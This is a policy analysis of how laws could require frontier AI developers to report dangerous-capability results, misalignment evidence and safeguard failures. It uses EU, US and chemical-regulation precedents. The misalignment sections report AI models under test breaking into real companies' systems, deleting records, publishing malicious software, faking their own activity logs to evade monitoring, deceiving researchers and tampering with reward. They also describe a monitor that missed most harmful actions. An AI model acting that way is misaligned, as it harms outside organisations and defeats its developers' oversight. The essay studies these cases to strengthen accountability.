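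The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to take corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

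The AI Office soon began using these powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Huxiu reports that more than 30 developers received requests, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

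A formal request from the Commission can bring out findings that developers don't have to volunteer, and the Act lets the Commission fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer. The EPA used a similar power against DuPont after the company left workers' blood results out of its reply to a question about PFOA. But the regulator has to know what to ask. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had called for a safety unit of 100.

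These are the European duties in the form used above for California and New York:

| Duty | Trigger | Reporter | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 incident report (high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for the most severe | National authority where the incident happened | Set by member states |
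| Article 55 incident report | A serious incident | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code incident report | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Signatories | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | None for breaching the Code alone; as above if the failure also breaches Article 55 |
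| Code Model Report | Placing a model on the EU market | Signatories | By the day of release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | As for the Code incident report |
| Code Model Report update | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined | Signatories | A "reasonable" time to complete, then 5 business days from internal approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office | As for the Code incident report |

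## Writing the trigger for dangerous-capability results

A developer that gets a bad result from a dangerous-capability evaluation has to be able to tell whether the law requires a report. A legislature could require one when a model crosses a threshold in the developer's own safety framework, when it crosses a threshold set by the regulator, or, as under section 8(e), when the developer obtains any result that reasonably supports a conclusion of serious risk. Thresholds are easier to apply, but a developer can arrange to stay below them. The last trigger is harder to evade, but it is also harder to obey because companies can't be sure what it covers.

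### What the US government proposed in 2024

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have collected test results without anyone having to decide which ones mattered. The trigger was computing power (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover red-team test results, such as whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found software vulnerabilities or could copy itself. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

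A company could not have avoided this rule by redrawing a threshold or deciding that a result was unimportant. But it would not have had to report urgent findings without being asked. If the January panel of biologists had met in late February, just after the company answered the winter questions, the next notice would have been due on April 15 and the answers might not have arrived until mid-May, when the public would already have been using the model for two months.

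The rule rested on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and on the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) had already warned that the government had used this power only for limited surveys of the defence industry, and that the power might not support permanent reporting. In mid-November, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have made the rule final.

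*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities as well as actual incidents, and listed examples in cybersecurity and biology. It left open whether a report should be due at a fixed time before or after release, or when a model crosses a threshold, and suggested that a threshold might be harder to define.

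O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained unprompted that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They predict that vague definitions would lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to withhold reports for fear that anything outside the definition would have no legal protection.

### Thresholds set by the developer

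The simplest trigger would use developers' existing thresholds. Their staff know the tests and already decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If the law had required a report once OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold, nobody would have needed to argue about whether the result was serious enough to report.

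The problem is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. Suppose a framework sets the threshold at "substantial help to a person with basic training", and a new model comes close. The company could change the threshold to "substantial help at every stage of an attack", and the same result would fall well short. It might have good scientific reasons for the change, since the early thresholds were partly guesswork. A law could allow such changes but apply the threshold in force when the test began. It could also require the company to report any loosening, together with the results that would have crossed the old threshold.

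A developer can also leave it unclear whether its model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did for the lower weapons threshold in its system card for Mythos 5.1. A trigger that required a definite finding might then never take effect, so it is safer to require a report once the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

Even if a developer is honest about its thresholds, each one triggers a report only the first time a model crosses it. After OpenAI had placed Astra at "critical", a later model that was far better at hacking would trigger no new report unless the framework had a higher level. The trigger is also unfair to cautious companies, because a developer with many low thresholds would report often, while one whose framework didn't mention biology would not have to report anything about it.

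### Thresholds set by the regulator

A regulator could set the same threshold for every developer, as the EPA did for acute poisoning, but AI evaluations are less portable than toxicity tests. A dose that kills half the rats in one laboratory should kill roughly half in another. Some of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a test built for one company's AI model may not transfer easily to another's. The score also depends on which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how hard the testers work. A developer that gave its model ten attempts at each task instead of a hundred might stay below the threshold without falsifying anything.

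Fixed score thresholds also go out of date. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions with images, more than twice the human experts' average. A regulator that had set its threshold at that average, a score that once would have seemed alarming, would probably now get a report on every frontier model. With a threshold of 0.60, it would not have received a report of this result.

The regulator could reduce both problems by specifying the capability and the test conditions as well as the score, and by reviewing all three every year. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that standardising which "redline capabilities" developers test for may be easier than standardising the tests themselves. But any list of capabilities covers only the dangers that someone anticipated.

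### Any result that reasonably supports a conclusion

The wording of section 8(e) has no such gap, but it leaves companies unsure what to report, and decades of guidance have not resolved this. In comments reproduced in the EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, 3M complained that many parts of the guidance were ambiguous and left companies confused about which studies to submit. It asked for a single up-to-date reference and for binding regulations. Given its history, 3M has an interest in blaming the rules, but the EPA accepted that its main guidance was due for an update.

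A developer could exploit the vagueness by reporting too much. If it released a model every two months, it could report with each release that the new model was slightly more capable in biology than the last. These notices would all be true, but the important one would be hard to pick out. O'Brien and colleagues expected a national reporting office to receive between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year, most of them at first from five to ten companies. An office could probably cope with that number if developers had to state in each report which earlier report it updated and how much the finding had changed.

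Under any of the three triggers, a developer could also test less and so have nothing to report, a danger that Kolt and colleagues raise. Only a separate duty to test would prevent this, but a small trial shows that the trigger's wording can strengthen or weaken the incentive to test less.

### An uplift trial with 18 successes against 10

Suppose a developer recruits 80 people with some training in biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Half can use the internet but no AI, and 10 of these 40 succeed. The other half can also use the new model with its safeguards off, and 18 succeed. The success rates are 25% and 45%, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

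With only 40 people in each group, part of that difference could be luck. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if the developer repeated the trial, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.104, or 10.4 percentage points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 20.4 points, on either side of the result, so it runs from just below 0 to just above 40. Because the interval includes zero, the result narrowly fails the conventional test of statistical significance.

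Whether the developer has to report depends on the trigger. The thresholds here are invented.

| Trigger | Does the trial fire it? |
|---|---|
| Developer's threshold: the model at least doubles the success rate | No, because 45% is 1.8 times 25% |
| Regulator's threshold: measured uplift of at least 15 points | Yes |
| Regulator's threshold: statistically significant uplift | No |
| Result reasonably supports a conclusion of serious risk | Yes |

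If the rule required statistical significance, the government would not learn of a model that, on the best available estimate, lets nearly twice as many people succeed. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 40 points, and the data fit the two extremes about equally well. If one more person with the model had succeeded, the interval would have run from about 2 to 43 points and the developer would have had to report. The outcome also depends on the choice of test. The same 18 successes would have been significant under a one-sided test, which checks only whether the model helps, not whether it hinders.

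A trigger based on statistical significance also gives developers a reason to run small trials, which are less likely to produce a significant result even when the model does help people succeed. The table below gives the approximate chance that a developer would have to report, assuming that 25% of people succeed without the model.

| Rule and size of trial | If the model gives no help | If the model truly adds 20 points |
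|---|---|---|
| Significant uplift, 40 people per group | 3% | 50% |
| Significant uplift, 20 people per group | 3% | 30% |
| Measured uplift of 15 points, 40 per group | 8% | 73% |
| Measured uplift of 15 points, 20 per group | 18% | 69% |

Under the significance rule, a developer that wanted to avoid reporting a dangerous model could halve its trial and cut the chance of having to report from about 50% to 30%. Under the 15-point rule, halving the trial would barely reduce that chance and would more than double the chance of a false alarm about a harmless model, so the developer would have a reason to run a larger trial. Even the larger trial would lead to a report on a harmless model about one time in twelve, but that seems acceptable when the report can include the interval and the developer's doubts about it.

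A rule that judged each trial separately would also let the developer withhold results that are significant only when combined. If the developer ran the trial again and got exactly the same numbers, neither result would be significant alone, but together they would give an interval of about 6 to 34 points, which excludes zero.

The EPA's test for tumours, a "statistically or biologically significant" increase, avoids most of this because a result can qualify through its size and nature even if it is not statistically significant. An AI law could similarly refer to results that are "statistically or practically significant".

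### What counts as already known

The section 8(e) exemption for corroborating findings can let a company withhold a study for years. EPA (2017) records that the chemical company Elementis held a study on lung cancer for more than six years and submitted it only in response to a subpoena. The plain words of the statute would have required Elementis to report the study, but EPA's own guidance says the agency is "adequately informed already" of corroborating information. Under that guidance, a study is corroborating unless it shows an effect "of a more serious degree or a different kind" than was already known.

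A chemical's effects stay the same, and knowledge about them accumulates. AI models change, so the authority can't tell from a finding about last year's model what this year's can do. But if every improvement counts as a new finding, developers will have to report on every model.

Suppose 25% of people succeed at the laboratory task without AI, and the success rates with four successive models are 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. If the law requires a report only when a model's rate is at least 10 points higher than its predecessor's, the developer never reports, even though uplift reaches 20 points. If the law requires a report for any increase, the developer reports four times. It would be better to compare each model's rate with the last rate the developer reported to the authority, or with the rate without AI if it has reported nothing. With the same 10-point margin, the developer would then report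 the second and fourth models.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. A developer could give the comparison group an older model, or a rival's, on the grounds that anybody can now get one. If 17 people in that group succeeded, compared with 18 using the new model, the uplift would almost vanish. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release the model, because it shows how much danger that one release adds. But it would fail as a trigger, because every developer could point to the others' models while the total danger grew. Kolt and colleagues, in their list for biology, ask for improvements over "existing (non-AI) methods", and a law could use the same baseline.

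The EPA's rule that a known effect at a lower dose still counts as new also works well for AI. The equivalent is a known capability that now requires less expertise or computing power. If the authority knows that a model can help people with doctorates, it does not yet know that the next one can help people with only a school certificate, or that a model small enough to run on a laptop can do the same.

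The exemption for public information should be narrower than the EPA's. A developer should not have to report a publicly available academic paper about its model. But news about another company's model should not excuse a developer from reporting its own result, because the authority needs to know which companies have the capability. A sentence deep in the developer's own system card should not excuse it either, for the reasons shown by the DuPont case. The developer could send the authority the page and state which result is new.

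### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A real finding disclosed in December 2026 shows how differently the triggers work. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

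Each discovery shows both that certain cryptography is weak and that a model can find such weaknesses. The second is a dangerous-capability result, because anyone who obtained the model might be able to use it to find them too. A developer might still argue that the flaws are not findings about its model, because they lie in mathematics that people were using long before these models existed.

A trigger based on the developer's own thresholds might not have fired. OpenAI had already declared one model "critical" for cybersecurity in September, and neither company has linked the discoveries to a threshold. A regulator's threshold would have worked only if its list of capabilities had included cryptography. That was possible, since the 2024 list by Kolt and colleagues includes evidence that a system can compromise "cryptographic systems or protocols". But it would have been hard to set a score,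 because a model that finds one serious flaw in a widely used system has demonstrated the capability, whatever its success rate on other problems.

The reasonable-support trigger would almost certainly have fired, unless it also required the danger to be immediate. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), as finding no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). These statements are compatible, but a company's lawyers could have used the first to argue that a duty limited to imminent danger did not apply.

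Earlier publication would not have exempted the companies either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. A weakness in cryptography that people rely on is plainly "of a more serious degree", though a developer might have called its later discovery corroborating because the post had already shown that an AI model could find new cryptographic attacks.

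Both companies apparently went to the government even though no AI law clearly required it, which is some evidence that voluntary reporting can work. But this case was unusually easy for them because the fault lay in mathematics rather than in a product, and they needed to protect their own systems, which they now plan to move to newer cryptography by mid-2027. A developer whose bad result might delay a profitable release has much less reason to volunteer it. Outsiders also can't check how promptly the companies acted. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

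### A narrow and a broad wording

A narrow trigger would combine the two kinds of threshold and close the easiest ways around them:

> A frontier developer must report a test result if the measured result reaches a level the regulator has set for a listed capability, or if the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own framework, as that framework stood when the test began. The result need not be statistically significant.

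A broad trigger would follow section 8(e), but compare the finding with what the developer has already reported:

> A frontier developer must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model, without its safeguards, could help cause mass harm to a materially greater degree, at materially lower cost, with materially less skill, or in a different way than the developer has already reported to the authority. The information may be a preliminary result, an expert's opinion or a single output. It need not be statistically significant, and the danger need not be immediate.

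The words "without its safeguards" stop a developer from arguing that its filters have already dealt with the result. The 2024 rule similarly counted a model as dangerous even if users received it with technical safeguards.

| Finding | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five biologists rate the model's help highly | Only if a regulator's level or the developer's own threshold covers expert ratings | Yes |
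| 18 people succeed with the model and 10 without | Yes, if the regulator's level is 15 points | Yes |
| A model is slightly better than the one before | Only if it reaches a level or may have crossed a threshold | Only once the gains since the last report are material |
| A model finds a weakness in widely used cryptography | Only if the regulator or the developer has listed cryptography | Yes |

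The broad wording is the better basis for a law because the narrow wording can miss both the biologist and cryptography cases. Developers would still argue over what is "material", but a legislature could reduce those arguments by letting the regulator publish levels at which a result always counts, much as the EPA's poisoning table supplements the general sentence in section 8(e). A developer whose trial showed 20 points of uplift would then have to report it, while one whose trial showed 12 would still have to decide whether the result was material given what else it knew about the model.

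## Writing the trigger for evidence of misalignment and for safeguard failures

A dangerous-capability test usually ends in a score or a rating. Evidence of misalignment is more often a record of something a model did, and the developer has to work out why the model did it before anyone can say how much it matters. The developer may later change its explanation. On July 30, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered three organisations' real systems during hacking tests, and judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after studying the same transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. A law that required reports only of "misalignment" would have let Anthropic argue in July that it had nothing to report.

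### Why a log is harder to judge than a score

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which an automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour. Its Claude Mythos 5 model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic is unsure how much these figures mean, because the tester was pushing the models to misbehave and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary work. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly identified at least part of its situation as fake.

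A model that recognises a test can distort the result by behaving better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it expects that nobody will be hurt. While on the real internet, Mythos 5 had also wrongly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated.

Setting a threshold rate would not help much, because the rate depends heavily on which runs the developer counts. In July Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the worst incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in four runs out of five. The two figures cover different models and setups, but a developer that could choose which runs to count could greatly raise or lower the rate it reports.

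Requiring a report on every individual case could produce more reports than the authority could handle. Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of the internal outputs that Anthropic monitored, but if a company's agents produced ten million outputs a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean a thousand cases daily. Exempting all behavior that rare, however, would also exempt a single case in which an agent copied its own weights to an outside server.

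A single transcript can be falsely reassuring. An internal research model in the July disclosure stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign. When the company later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the attack continued in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Evidence from training is perhaps the hardest to judge at the time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises meant to teach the model to accept a legitimate obstacle and stop. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises, which employees found much more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. The company now calls the choice a mistake and thinks it probably made the model more misaligned. Few regulators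 would have considered the small difference significant, and a duty based on reasonable support would probably not have applied until later experiments showed what the exercises did.

The law can avoid making the duty to report depend on what a model believed. Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is hard to define if the definition is based on an AI agent's intentions. Anthropic regrets making strong claims in July about what its models believed from what the models had written. But an investigator can establish that an agent falsified a log or entered a system without permission, whatever the agent thought it was doing.

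### Whether behaviour in a test should count

California's SB 53 excludes deception that a developer draws out with a test designed for that purpose. There is a good argument for a similar exclusion in an adverse-finding duty, because researchers sometimes make models misbehave deliberately. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes training a model on 80 exercises where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The experiment usefully showed how flawed training can produce dangerous behaviour. If a company had to report such a model as if it were a dangerous product, it might not run similar experiments again.

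But SB 53's exclusion covers more behaviour as developers learn what to test for. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested a model in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Its models attacked real organisations under such conditions by accident, outside any test designed to elicit that behaviour. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. If its next model deceives the company in that exercise to get around a control, the company can say that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour.

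A narrower exclusion would cover only behaviour that the developer deliberately trained or instructed a model to display. An instruction to attack a practice target would not excuse an attack on a real company. Other behaviour in tests would count if it was severe, repeated or unexplained:

- **Severe** behaviour is conduct that could have caused serious harm or disabled oversight if the model had done the same thing in real use. A model that switches off its monitor would qualify after a single run.
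- **Repeated** behaviour appears in differently designed tests, or returns after the developer has tried to correct it. A thousand runs of one badly built exercise would not be enough.
- **Unexplained** behaviour is conduct whose cause the developer cannot demonstrate.

A developer could easily abuse the last of these, because developers can nearly always suggest a cause. Anthropic's explanation in July seemed reasonable. It said that someone had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The company later tested that explanation by editing the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised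 its attack.

The law could require the same kind of check, accepting a developer's explanation only if the developer had removed the supposed cause and seen the behaviour stop. Until then, the developer would have to treat severe-looking behaviour in a test as unexplained and report it, with its preferred explanation attached. Less serious results could go into a periodic summary, which Arnold and Llerena think suits much of what companies learn about unreleased models.

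### Models under test that entered real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a closed test environment before they could hack Hugging Face. In the cases that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the following two months, the internet connection appears to have been open already.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents across seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's application before it stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

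Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they were doing. But it considers their conduct worse than any similar conduct described in its earlier system cards, and its pre-release audits had given no indication of it. The transcripts would be an adverse finding even if the systems had turned out to be simulated, because they show a model less well controlled than the company had told the public. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

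On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a related case from its own testing. The institute said it had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, and that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions there.

Meta's case became public the next day. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold quotes a spokesperson who said that the Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside company running the test, and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) issued a letter calling for federal testing standards and "disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations".

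Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that the model guessed a password in one case and used credentials found online in the other two. According to Google, the model stopped each time after identifying the company as real. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July. The public learned of Google's case from a newspaper on September 18. A 30-day deadline counted from Irregular's notice would have expired in August.

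Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24 and published them on July 30, so it must have told the Commission within a week of identifying them. Google said it had made sure that the three companies knew, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have said whether it told an authority.

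OpenAI also eventually filed an EU incident report about the German website its agents had used as a message board. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents had used the site for two months and left about 18,000 posts before outside researchers noticed.

### The model OpenAI decided not to release

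On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which the model ignored instructions during internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

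These results are an adverse finding without an incident. A regulator would need them even though OpenAI acted on them, because a shelved model still exists and its developer may use it internally. The developer will also probably reuse much of the same training for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, and a regulator that had seen the earlier results could have asked what the company had changed.

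The test results, rather than the decision to shelve the model, should trigger the report. If the decision were the trigger, a developer could avoid reporting by releasing the model.

No public statement shows that OpenAI gave these results to an authority. In August, by contrast, OpenAI delayed the earlier GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

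OpenAI had also just adopted a voluntary trigger. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, sets out which examples of misalignment the company will disclose. Shortly before, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI had called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A law should cover both incidents, such as the German website, and properties, such as the tendency to deceive that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra before it had caused an incident. A voluntary framework can't guarantee that either will be reported, because the company can change it at any time.

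### What each set of rules would have required

The table below applies the main reporting rules to these cases. Apart from Cal OES's decision on the Hugging Face hack, the entries on the law are inferences from the text of the rules, and no court has tested them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act share a column because they use the same definition.

| Case | Duty modelled on section 8(e) | SB 53 and RAISE as amended | RAISE as first passed | EU Code of Practice | Authority told, as far as is public |
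|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | Yes, from the first escapes in May | No under SB 53, according to Cal OES; RAISE probably the same | Probably | Probably, though the main model was unreleased | European Commission |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes | No, because there was no injury and no sign of concealment | Probably, at least for Mythos 5 | Probably for models on the EU market; doubtful for the research model | European Commission, about the first three |
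| Meta's Muse Spark enters a company's systems | Probably | No | Arguable | No, because Meta has not signed; Article 55 of the AI Act might apply | None |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Arguable, because the model stopped | No | Arguable | Arguable, depending on whether the breaches were "serious" | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably | Probably not, especially if the deception came from tests designed to elicit it | Doubtful | No incident report; possibly an updated Model Report on a similar model | None |

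The SB 53 decision on Hugging Face is a closer call than it looks. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception to evade monitoring. Cal OES may have thought that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, but a spokesperson said only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

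Under the original RAISE Act, the argument would have been about whether there was "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. Anthropic could have pointed out that its models used basic techniques against weakly protected systems. A regulator could have answered that Mythos 5 persisted for hours despite strong evidence that its targets were real, and that a more capable model with the same tendency could do far more damage.

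The EU entries depend partly on whether the AI Act covers models still in testing, which is unsettled. A regulator could point out that the Act's research exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026).

Google's is the hardest case for the duty modelled on section 8(e). A model stopping on its own is some evidence that its training worked. But Anthropic's research model also stopped, and reruns suggested that it usually would not have. If similar reruns at Google had shown the same thing, Google would have had little argument left for not reporting.

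### Four kinds of safeguard failure

A developer can usually recognise a safeguard failure more easily than misalignment, because it knows what the safeguard was supposed to do. But safeguard failures are numerous, because testers constantly look for ways past a model's protections and often find them. A workable trigger therefore has to distinguish between failures.

**Testers find a weakness.** One example is SecureBio's discovery that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of one set of hazardous requests. OpenAI corrected the weakness before release. Anthropic found a more troubling example when it tested its monitoring on the summer's transcripts. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat them as having no real stakes. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. No one had exploited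 the weakness, but Anthropic had publicly described this monitor in its August risk report as part of its protection against sabotage by its own models.

**Users exploit a weakness.** Someone outside the company gets past a safeguard and obtains help that could contribute to mass harm. The developer often can't tell whether that person is an attacker, a student or a hobbyist, so the duty should not depend on proof of bad intent. It also should not depend on whether the person used the help successfully.

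**A control is off, or never worked.** A safeguard can fail this way without anyone defeating it. The clearest case is the filters missing from Anthropic's contractor traffic for eleven months, but Anthropic has described others. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms. Some training runs accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic also monitored many outside evaluations only by checking a sample of transcripts afterwards.

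A developer could not reasonably report every slip of this kind. Anthropic's August review also found several configuration errors that models had exploited without affecting anything outside the test environment. A missing control matters most when the developer has relied on it to tell the authority or the public that a model is safe. That statement becomes false when the control stops working, even if no one exploits the gap.

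**Someone breaches the model's security.** A person, a government or the model itself copies the weights, or someone alters them without permission. A company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can turn a filter back on, so the duty should apply as soon as the developer has good reason to suspect a breach, whether or not any harm has followed. A failed attempt would be worth reporting only if the attacker had reached the systems that hold the weights, since large companies face such attempts constantly.

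### Whether unexploited weaknesses should count

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of ordinary software and devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They report in stages to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Stage | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The existence of the exploited vulnerability and, where known, the countries affected |
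| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and of the attack, and what the manufacturer and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available | The severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and a model available only as an online service probably falls outside it unless it forms part of such a product. A manufacturer must report a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Reporting is voluntary if the manufacturer's own staff or well-meaning researchers found the flaw and nobody has exploited it.

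That limit makes sense for ordinary software. Manufacturers find large numbers of flaws and repair most of them without incident. A government database of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for spies and criminals, as would a database of ways around AI safeguards.

The reasons for waiting are weaker for AI models. A software company can usually repair a flaw with an update, but an AI developer may be unable to remove a weakness from its model and only able to add another filter on top. Misuse may also leave no trace except a conversation that nobody reads. Even hacking can go unnoticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact in July had not detected the intrusions. If a safeguard against biological weapons has a flaw, the first reliable evidence that someone has exploited it could be an attack.

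In the contractor case, Anthropic found no clear misuse of the unfiltered access, so a rule limited to active exploitation, like the European one, would not have required it to report anything.

An AI law should therefore require developers to report some weaknesses that no one has exploited. The most important are those that expose a capability for mass harm in a model that people other than the developer's testers can use. The law could exempt developers from individually reporting a weakness that they repair and retest before giving anyone else access. This exception gives them a reason to fix problems early. It would be wrong for a toxic chemical, because the maker cannot repair it.

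The Cyber Resilience Act's notification is also a useful model for the contents of a report. An authority needs to know which safeguard failed, what the failure exposed, for how long and to how many people. It rarely needs the method of bypassing the safeguard in the first report, and omitting it reduces the damage if the report leaks.

### Narrow and broad wordings

For misalignment, a narrow trigger would list conduct and keep an exclusion like SB 53's:

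> A frontier developer must report any case in which its model enters a system without authorisation, disables or evades a safeguard, or falsifies a record of its own actions, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The duty applies even if nobody was harmed, the developer has not released the model, or the model appeared to treat its surroundings as simulated. The developer may report similar cases together.

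A broad trigger would cover what the conduct suggests about the model:

> A frontier developer must report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model is materially more likely to cause serious harm through unauthorised actions, or to evade oversight, than the developer has told the authority. Behaviour in a test counts if it is severe, if it recurs in differently designed tests or after an attempt to correct it, or if the developer has not shown that removing the suspected cause stops it. Behaviour the developer deliberately trained or instructed a model to display does not count.

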